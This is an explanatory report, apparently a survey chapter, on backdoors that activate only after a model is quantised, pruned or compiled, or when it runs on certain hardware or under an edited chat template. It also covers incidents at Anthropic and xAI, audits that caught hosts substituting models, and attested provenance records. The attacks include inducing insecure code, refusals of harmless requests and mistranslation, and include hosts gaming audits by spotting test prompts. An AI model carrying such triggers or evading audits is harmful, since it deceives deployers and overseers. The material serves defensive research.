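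Real grids are finer. An 8-bit format has up to 256 levels and a 4-bit format has 16, and the software scales the grid separately for each block of weights. But a language model has billions of weights, and most of them can shift slightly without changing their rounded value, so an enormous number of full-precision models turn into the same quantised model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that these full-precision models can behave differently from one another. Someone could therefore publish a well-behaved model that becomes badly behaved when a user quantises it.

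### Behaviour that appears only after quantisation

Researchers demonstrated this attack on small image classifiers before they tried it on language models. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes models that become useless, or acquire a backdoor, only when the user quantises them.

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to language models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They tested three kinds of bad behaviour: writing insecure code, refusing harmless requests, and mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers. They designed each attacked model to misbehave under three common quantisation methods, one 8-bit and two 4-bit.

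Those methods are simple enough for users to run on their own computers. A follow-up paper, *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), covered nine variants of a more complex method used with GGUF, a file format popular among people who run models at home. Dardini and colleagues attacked two English-to-Ukrainian translation models and counted how often the translations of 1,000 artificial military messages swapped the words for friendly and enemy forces.

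| Experiment | Model | What the researchers measured | Full precision | After quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | StarCoder-3b | Code with no detected vulnerability | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-2b | Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | Code with no detected vulnerability | 99.7–100% | 13.5–20.0% |
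| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Harmful requests answered | 8.0% | 93.7% |
| Dardini and colleagues | M2M100-1.2B | Friend and enemy swapped | 0% | 83.3–85.0% |

In full-precision tests, the attacked versions of StarCoder-3b and Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the originals, which wrote secure code 70.5% and 71.5% of the time, respectively. Scores on general knowledge tests changed little. The attacked translation models were easier to suspect because, even at full precision, their translations scored 5 to 6 points lower than those of the original models on a standard 100-point quality measure.

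All these models are small, and none of the experiments shows that anyone has used the attack outside a laboratory. But the measured effect is large, and several groups have reproduced it.

The number of bits alone does not determine whether an attack works. Dardini and colleagues prepared one translation model to swap terms under an 8-bit method, and it swapped 84% of them. It still swapped 46% under one 4-bit method, but only 5% under two others. To be useful to an auditor, an inventory entry would therefore have to name the exact method and, ideally, the software version, rather than just "4-bit".

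Whether a static audit could list the decisive item depends on who quantises the model. With GGUF, a third party often quantises the model and uploads the result, and Hugging Face hosts more than 70,000 such models. The quantised file then has its own hash, and an auditor can list and test it. With the simpler methods, the user's software often quantises the model after download. In that case, the deployer makes the decisive choice after the audit, so an inventory of the published file cannot include it.

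*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes the same kind of attack for pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to make it more efficient to run. The published model seems harmless until a user prunes it with one of the three standard methods in vLLM, a widely used inference program. The attacker does not need to know which method the user will pick.

### Defences against quantisation attacks

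The most direct defence is to test the quantised model, as Egashira and colleagues recommend for both users and model-sharing sites. This should work well against the attacks in the table, because those models misbehave on many ordinary requests without a secret trigger. Testing the quantised StarCoder-3b on a few dozen coding tasks would have exposed the attack.

Another defence is to add a small amount of random noise to the weights before quantising them, so that some weights round differently than the attacker planned. In the 2024 experiments, this raised the share of one quantised model's code that was secure from 18.5% to 97.5%. A tenth as much noise raised it only to 32.6%, while ten times the original amount cut the model's score on programming tasks from 43.6% to 13.8%. In the 2025 experiments, the best amount of noise for one model was ten times the best amount for another, so a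 defender has to tune it for each model.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of defences, testing four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights against three attacks. One attack, from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), made a quantised Gemma model refuse every harmless request in the test, compared with 0.45% at full precision. A suitable amount of noise worked against most of these attacks, as did QuantGuard, an earlier defence that adjusts how each weight is rounded.

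Added noise and QuantGuard both failed against a fourth attack, which worked differently. It succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 59% with added noise and 69% with QuantGuard. The new defence, ReQOR, reduced the success rate to 0.3%.

ReQOR runs the full-precision and quantised versions of each part of the model on 50 harmless prompts and finds where their outputs differ most. It then adds a correction that restores the full-precision calculation in those places. The defender does not need to know what the attack is, or whether there is one. But the method assumes that the full-precision model is harmless, so the original file still needs an audit.

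ReQOR also uses up some of the memory that quantisation saves. The full correction raised the average size of the quantised models from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, compared with 9.74 GiB at full precision. A smaller correction needed only 2.90 GiB but let the fourth attack succeed 7% of the time. With the full correction, one of the other attacks still made a model refuse 11% of harmless requests. Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR against an attacker who knows about it and designs the model to evade it.

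### Compilers and hardware

A compiler translates a model into a program that runs faster on particular hardware. It may merge several operations into one or do some of the arithmetic in advance, and either can change the rounding. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) first ran 100 random test images through three ordinary image classifiers, before and after compiling the classifiers with each of three common compilers. Compiling always changed the outputs, by around a millionth or less, but never changed the predicted category.

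They then built models that turn these tiny differences into a backdoor. A small pattern in the corner of an image had no effect before compilation, but after compilation with official, unmodified compilers, it made the models give the attacker's chosen label for 96.6% to 100% of test images. This held for six classifiers, three compilers, and both CPUs and GPUs. An attack prepared for one compiler did not always work with another.

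Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models about the same scores as clean models. Comparing the compiled and uncompiled versions on normal images would not have revealed the backdoors either, because the two versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found inputs on which compilation changed the prediction for 31 of them. They found these inputs by searching for near-ties between categories, so the changed predictions are not evidence that anyone had tampered with the models. The result does show that the 100 random images in the first test were too few to reveal rare disagreements.

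*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) extends the attack to language models, with seven models, four tasks and three optimised backends (the software that runs the model's calculations). The bad behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a trigger and the model runs on the optimised backend, so a tester who has only one of these in place sees nothing unusual. Testing the deployed configuration is therefore necessary to find this attack but may not be enough, unlike for the quantisation attacks that need no trigger.

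Even the type of GPU can be the hidden condition. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) studies models whose predictions depend on which GPU runs them. The experiments compared GPUs from one manufacturer and processed one input at a time, so that differences in software or batch size could not explain the results.

A compiler has a name and a version, so an inventory of the running system could list it along with its settings. Some compilers produce a file that an auditor can hash and test, while others compile the model in memory each time the model starts. But a supplier who publishes a model usually does not know which compiler or GPU its customers will use, and a cloud operator may move a service from one type of GPU to another. Only the deployer can keep this part of the inventory accurate.

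### Prompt templates shipped with the model

A chatbot's prompt template combines the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any standing instructions into the single text that the model receives. Someone who edits the template can add or alter instructions without changing the weights.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) examines this risk in GGUF files, which store the chat template alongside the quantised weights. Inference programs read the template automatically when they load the model. An attacker needs only ordinary file-editing tools to change it, not computing power for training or access to the computer where the model will run.

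Here the decisive factor is the template, an artefact that a static audit is well placed to examine. It is readable text, usually short, and an auditor can compare it with the one the original developer published. An audit would miss the change if it looked only at the weights, or if it scanned the file for malicious code without reading the template as instructions to the model.

Editing the template changes the hash of the whole file, but third parties make many GGUF files, so the original developer may never have published a hash to compare it with.

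An auditor can learn what the model does by default by reading the template in the file. But an operator can tell the inference program to use a different template or add a system prompt without changing the file or its hash.

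## Reports from live services: changes outside the audited files

Changes outside a model's files also affect paying customers, sometimes for weeks before anyone finds the cause. The most detailed accounts come from companies explaining their own faults.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers, 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

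The first fault sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. These requests got worse answers. The fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

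About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected far more than others, because their follow-up requests were likely to go to the same wrong server. Misdirected requests were much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

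The second fault was a configuration error introduced on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. People who wrote in English could see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and programmers could get code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault had a longer history. The model computed the probability of each possible next token in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Operations at different precisions could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

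In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed code meant to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and at certain batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the fault only in Claude Haiku 3.5, and reversed the change there on 4 September. It later reversed it for two other models, although it could not reproduce the fault in one of them.

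Anthropic's tests missed all these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic began investigating in late August, after complaints became more frequent. Anthropic's public status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), marked it resolved on 17 September.

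### Three changes to Claude Code, 2026

A similar series of complaints in spring 2026 led Anthropic to publish *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time, the causes were in the software around the model. The model's weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At the old setting, the program sometimes took so long that it seemed frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly worse results at the new setting. The company displayed a notice of the change in the program, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. After complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, the company restored the old setting on 7 April.

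The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. An unrelated change to the display also hid it in most sessions, so Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

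On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make the model less wordy. The line limited the text between tool calls (requests by the model to run another program) to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance for two models. The company removed the line on 20 April.

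### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users found a new line in its system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find it because xAI had made the prompt public, as Fortune (2025) reported. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee and said that the company had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

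On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed Grok's system prompt without permission, according to an xAI post reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Grok then began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the problem was over within hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

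Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process. The company promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and said it would publish its prompts on GitHub. heise online pointed out that the company had not explained how the person had gained such extensive access.

The July incident began with a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update brought back a set of old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI's engineers experimented with the wording of the instructions to find the cause, and the company named three lines in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). One told Grok not to be afraid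 of offending "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

Musk gave a somewhat different explanation on 12 July. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). The two explanations are compatible, since the same three lines might have done less harm with different weights. If so, an audit of either the weights or the prompt alone could have missed the danger.

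Operators also edit prompts to correct a model's behaviour. A few days later, xAI changed Grok 4's system prompt because the model had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering some questions, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

### Records that could have shown the changes

None of the changes in this table would have appeared in an inventory of the model's own files. For each change, the last column gives a record that could have shown it.

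| Change | Time live | Record that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days until the first fix | A log of which server handled each request |
| Error in the TPU servers' configuration | Up to 8 days | The servers' settings, for a reader who knew the correct ones |
| Compiler fault in token selection | About 10 days in Haiku 3.5 | The compiler's version and the token-selection code, but neither would have been an obvious warning |
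| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code | 34 days | The program's default settings |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 15 days | The program's source code |
| Word limits in Claude Code's prompt | 4 days | The full system prompt |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | A few hours | The full system prompt |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours | The complete text sent to the model, including anything that other code added |

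A broader inventory that included the settings and prompts would help if the operator updated it with every change. Publishing Grok's prompt helped in February 2025. But a published prompt is useful only if it matches what the service sends to the model, and the July instructions came in through code elsewhere in the system.

The bugs are harder to catch with an inventory. The compiler fault was unknown when it began to affect users, so a search for known flaws would not have found it. Customers could tell from Claude Code's version number that the program had changed, but not that the new version deleted the model's reasoning.

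These cases became public because users complained and the companies chose to explain what had happened. Anthropic says it does not usually publish this much technical detail. These accounts leave out changes that nobody noticed or that companies did not disclose, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Researchers have run the same tests on many services to get a better idea of that.

### How a two-sample test works

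Many companies offer open-weight models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send prompts and receive answers. Researchers call one model offered by one company an endpoint. Because the weights are public, an auditor can run the model independently and compare its answers with the endpoint's. Individual answers normally vary, so the auditor has to compare many of them.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to both, collects several answers to each, and calculates

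distance = S(reference, reference) + S(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × S(reference, endpoint)

S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt. In the version that worked best, similarity is the number of positions where both answers have the same token. If the two sources behave identically, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the distance is zero on average.

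Suppose a prompt requires a one-word answer. The reference model returns "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, while the endpoint returns "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" 10%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5, two endpoint answers match with probability 0.82, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

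To see whether chance could explain the result, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the observed one.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They set the false-alarm rate at 5% and used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers to each. The test detected quantisation and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical signal to a model's text) with a median success rate of 77.4%, but it was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

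### Audits of hosted open-weight models

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models from Meta. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision and failed it only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints, or 35%, failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed for all four models and Amazon Bedrock's for three. Each test cost less than a dollar.

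Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights in its outputs about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. Perplexity's answers to the same prompt also seemed less varied than those from the original weights. Different sampling settings could explain this, but so could other causes, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed optimisations that could change a model's answers. Fireworks AI said it reused stored answers for similar prompts, and Together AI said it used quantisation. Fireworks failed for one model, but Together passed every test, so a disclosed change does not always make a detectable difference. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, but the team did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

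Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. They also trained text classifiers to tell a quantised model's answers from the original's, but these did no better than guessing. When asked what they were, the models could give their family and developer but not reliably their size or whether they were quantised, and a system prompt could make them give a false identity.

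A dishonest host can also use the cheaper model for only some requests. If it replaces a share q of the answers, the distance in the two-sample test is multiplied by q². In the cat-and-dog example, replacing 10% of the answers cuts the distance from 0.32 to 0.0032, so an auditor would need far more samples to detect the change. Cai and colleagues add that a host could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

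### Differences between hosts of one model

Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, publishes a tool for checking whether other hosts run them correctly. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released alongside Kimi K2.6, the company says that making a model public is "only half the battle" and that the other half is ensuring it runs correctly elsewhere. The page gives the company's own scores on three tests and the sampling settings, so that a host or customer can repeat the tests.

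Moonshot AI also sells access to the models, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* directs readers to that service. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that other hosts do worse, but the tool is open source, so other people can run the tests themselves.

One cause of such differences, an outdated chat template, is visible in the files. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to make Kimi K2 on vLLM match the near-perfect tool calling of Moonshot's own service. It recommends using copies of the model whose chat templates Moonshot had updated after certain revisions. A static audit could find an outdated template if the host let the auditor see it.

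Services hosting the same model can also differ in ways unrelated to the model's files. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. They listed 29 hosting companies, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Hosts differed less in listed price than in speed, maximum text length, supported request formats and error messages. A long document might fit within one host's limit but exceed another's, even if both ran identical weights.

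Li and colleagues work for QingCheng.AI, whose AI Ping service directs requests to different hosts, so the company benefits if customers believe the choice of host matters. They did not test whether the hosts used the same weights, and they say their data is better evidence about cost and speed than about the quality of answers.

### Monitoring endpoints over time

An endpoint can change the day after it passes an audit. An auditor can detect this by comparing the endpoint's answers with its earlier ones, even if the model's weights are secret. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the auditor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Almost any change to a model shifts these probabilities slightly. At one commercial model's prices, hourly checks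 would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the two-sample test.

They checked 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. 34 of the changes were to open-weight models, but those models also made up most of the endpoints.

The researchers asked some of the companies to explain earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. Some of the changes may have been harmless software or hardware updates, which the method cannot distinguish from a new model.

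Only some services reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts on which two first tokens are so close to equally likely that the endpoint alternates between them, even at temperature zero. A small change to the model usually makes one token clearly more likely, and the other stops appearing.

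They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The host had published an explanation for one of these. According to its public changelog, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights, on 29 January 2026. A hash of the original model's weights would not have revealed the switch.

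Eight changes in that time is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. But the two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so this does not show that changes became more common. Each study also excluded endpoints where its method did not work, so neither gives a reliable rate for the whole market.

### Resellers and false model names

The worst results come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries the developers do not serve. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three, with eight models each. A fingerprinting tool sent prepared questions to each endpoint and compared the answers with those of known models.

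Eleven of the 24 endpoints looked more like another model than the one advertised. On two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial with known models, the tool raised a false alarm 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so false alarms are very unlikely to explain all eleven results.

Some of the mismatches are hard to explain as cost-cutting. In four of the eleven cases, the tool identified a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Zhang and colleagues stress that a match supports but does not prove a claim about which model is running, and that a mismatch does not prove the seller intended to deceive. They did not contact the resellers, in case doing so led to changes in the endpoints, so they have no explanations from them.

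These figures apply only to the three services tested. The researchers chose them partly because they were popular, and all three sell access without documenting where it comes from. The results are not evidence about official APIs or established hosts.

### Why a difference does not reveal its cause

The same study shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a difference in results. Google's official Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while the three resellers' versions answered only about 37% correctly. Yet the fingerprinting tool identified all three as Gemini-2.5-flash. The resellers may have used the right model with different settings, or the tool may have been wrong, and we can't tell which from the test scores.

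*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts choose their own temperature, sampling limits, system prompts and software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference setup can therefore mistake an ordinary difference in settings for a different model. Gao and colleagues allowed for two numeric precisions, but an honest host's setup could differ from the reference in many other ways.

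*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often an audit designed to find substituted models also reacted to ordinary settings:

| What differed from the reference | Share of audits that flagged it |
|---|---|
| Same model, slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Same model, much higher temperature | 30% |
| Same model, temperature zero | 60% |
| Same model, different reasoning effort | 61% |
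| Different model | 78% |

A small change in temperature is easy to distinguish from a new model, but a change in reasoning effort is not. Anthropic changed Claude Code's reasoning effort in March 2026 while keeping the same weights, and an audit of this type could have flagged the change as a substitution.

Auditors can narrow down the cause by asking the host for its settings and repeating the comparison with those settings. But they then have to trust the host's answer, unless the host can supply signed evidence of what its servers were running.

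## Tests of signed records and environment verification

A host that wants to show which model and settings its servers use needs evidence that customers can check themselves. In 2024, Trail of Bits proposed three complements to an inventory, including verification of the environments in which a model trains and runs. Researchers have built several systems for this, which differ mainly in what their records cover and whom a reader still has to trust.

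### Hashes, signatures and build records

Suppose a hospital downloads a model that reads X-rays. A matching hash and a valid signature confirm that its copy is the file the publisher signed, but they do not show how the publisher made the model. The hospital needs a build record for that, which lists the build's inputs, its outputs and who ran it.

OpenSSF Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, signs machine-learning models. A large model usually consists of many files, so the tool hashes each one and signs the full list of hashes. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes it as a building block that needs other tools to track a model's history.

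The same foundation's SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provides a format for build records and guidance on protecting the build process. Some developers have begun to use it for fine-tuning. Another framework, in-toto, covers a whole series of steps. The project's owner specifies the order of the steps and who may carry out each one, and whoever carries out a step signs a record containing hashes of its inputs and outputs. If somebody replaces a cleaned dataset before training, the input hash in the training record will not match the output hash in the cleaning record.

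A signer could still show different records to different people, or quietly withdraw one. Sigstore, a software signing service, counters this with a public log that people can only add to. Each new entry changes a hash that summarizes the whole log, so outsiders who keep old hashes can detect a deletion.

All these records still depend on the honesty of whoever signs them, because a developer can leave a secret file out of the build record. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* points out that an auditor cannot be sure which inputs produced a set of weights.

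C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, recommends in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* storing a dataset's hash in a signed credential to detect poisoning. The hash cannot reveal poisoning that happened before the signing.

### A training job in a protected environment

Hardware-backed attestation replaces the developer's signature with one from the machine. Some processors can run software in protected memory that the machine's owner cannot read or change. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs this hash, called a measurement, with a key that the owner cannot extract. A verifier, such as a customer or regulator, compares the measurement with the value expected for that software. If the software is a training program that records its own inputs, a developer cannot make it record false inputs without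 changing the measurement.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built such a system for language models with Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. A training job goes through these steps:

1. The processor measures the virtual machine's software as it starts. The GPU provides signed evidence of its firmware and driver, and the two set up an encrypted connection.
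2. The person requesting the job names the operation, specifies the inputs and sends a number that has not been used before.
3. The host saves the inputs on an ordinary disk, where its owner could alter them. The program therefore hashes the data only once it is in protected memory.
4. The program trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
5. It puts the name of the operation, the requester's number and all the hashes into a report. The processor adds the measurement of the software, and a separate protected program signs the result.
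6. The verifier checks the signature, and checks the number to make sure that nobody has resubmitted an old report. It then compares the measurements with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA, and the dataset's hash with one from a source it trusts.

The signed report covers the model's design, training settings, dataset, tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and finished weights. Because it contains only hashes, a developer can keep the data and the weights secret.

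An inference request works in much the same way. Its report contains hashes of the question, the weights, the tokeniser, the answer and any earlier messages in the conversation. If the weights have the same hash as those in a training report, the customer can tell that the answer came from the model the developer trained on that dataset. This method can therefore tie a prediction to a model, which Brown and colleagues had said an AIBOM cannot do.

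Signed reports that include a hash of the weights in use would also expose some substitutions that outside tests of live services can only suggest. If Together AI had issued such reports when it redirected requests for one Mistral model to another, the hash would have changed immediately. A host that quantises a model can produce another report that links the published weights to the quantised ones and names the method.

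The inference report has no separate entry for the temperature or the system prompt. If the operator builds them into the measured software, changing them changes the measurement. The report needs another hash to cover them if the operator supplies them separately with each request. Someone has to realize that this hash is needed, but adding it is easy because the program that takes the measurements is an ordinary script.

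### Data order in a protected environment

Training programs usually read examples from the disk in random order. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order, so a verifier would have nothing to compare it with. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead use a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order because it converts each example to a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a very large prime.

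They also attach each example's position in the dataset before converting it. Suppose a dataset has three examples and the prime is 11:

| What happens | Numbers | Product | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program asks for examples 1, 2 and 3 | 3, 5, 7 | 105 | 6 |
| The program asks for examples 3, 1 and 2 | 7, 3, 5 | 105 | 6 |
| The disk returns example 2 when asked for 1, and 1 when asked for 2 | 4, 9, 7 | 252 | 10 |

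The changed remainder shows that the disk returned the wrong examples. This check defends against a storage system that secretly reorders the data, as in the attacks of Shumailov and colleagues.

The hash is the same for every order that the training program itself requests, so an auditor cannot learn the order from it. The order depends on the program's sampling code and random seed, so an auditor with the code can work it out if the measured settings include the seed. If the program gets its seed elsewhere and does not record it, the order remains unknown even though the attestation is valid. A dishonest trainer could also write a program that sorts the examples in a harmful way. The measurement would identify that program, but the verifier would have to know to reject it.

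A protected environment could also generate the random numbers used in training, so that the trainer could not hide a backdoor in them. Goldwasser and colleagues had suggested using a cryptographic proof instead, which needs no trusted hardware but is much slower. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite an earlier result in which cryptographically verifying a single training step of an image classifier took about 15 minutes.

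### The cost of attestation on GPUs

Major cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, offer GPUs that support protected environments. Chantasantitam and colleagues timed a range of jobs with and without their measurements. The training, fine-tuning, testing and dataset jobs below read their data from disk.

| Job | Without measurements | With measurements | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
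| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 774 seconds | 813 seconds | 5% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| Calculating statistics for a dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74% |
| Answering one question with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
| Answering 50 questions in one session | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |

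The paper gives lower percentages because it divides the extra time by the total time, including the measurements. For the single question, the time tripled, which the paper reports as an overhead of 66%.

Hashing accounts for most of the extra time, and producing the signed evidence usually takes about a second. The multiset hash adds about 2.5 milliseconds per example, which is little compared with training on the example but a lot compared with counting its words. For the single question, hashing the model's 15 gigabytes of weights took about 27 seconds, but this needs to happen only once per session, however many questions it contains.

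When the whole dataset fits in protected memory, an ordinary hash is enough, and the measurements added only three seconds to the training run. A multiset hash cannot be compared directly with a dataset's published hash, but the system can produce a report linking the two. Producing this report took 338 seconds for one-hundredth of the training collection. At that rate, the full collection would take a little over nine hours, though the report has to be produced only once.

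These figures exclude the overhead of the protected environment itself, because the machine used for comparison was already running one. Spoczynski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which protected environments on Intel processors slowed models such as Llama 2 by less than 10%. That experiment did not measure the slowdown on GPUs.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the overhead percentage depends on the baseline. The system, an earlier one by some of the same researchers, ran entirely on a CPU. It added at most 0.32% to training time, and much less for the larger models. But training a text classifier with only two million weights for five epochs took 59 hours, so almost any measurement would have added only a small percentage.

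Attesting single answers was again the exception, with overheads of 39% to 3,955%. Producing an attestation took around 30 milliseconds, while the smallest model answered in less than one millisecond. Duddu and colleagues suggest a faster method, which is to attest a signing key once and then sign each answer with it. They list its overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but these numbers are ratios, and the times they measured correspond to 17% to 117%.

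### Records made during training

Other prototypes place trust in different parts of the system. With AIBoMGen, built by Vandendriessche and colleagues, developers upload a dataset, a starting model and settings, and the platform does the training without protected hardware. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, writes an AIBOM in the CycloneDX format and signs it together with an in-toto record. Producing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

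The record is trustworthy only if developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype therefore supports only a few approved kinds of training, for classification and for predicting numbers. This restriction would rule out most research on new models. The reader must also trust the platform's operator, who holds the signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

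AIBoMGen detects changes to files after training, but a poisoned dataset in a valid format passes all its checks. Vandendriessche and colleagues list the number of epochs and the batch size among the settings for the record, but not the seed or the data order. A platform that runs the training could easily save both.

Atlas, a system built by Spoczynski and colleagues, records a model's history from data preparation to deployment. Each step runs in a protected environment and produces a signed record that includes the hashes of earlier records, so a verifier can trace a finished model back through every stage. The records go into a log that builds on Sigstore's. In preliminary tests on fine-tuning two text models, Atlas added less than 8% to training time.

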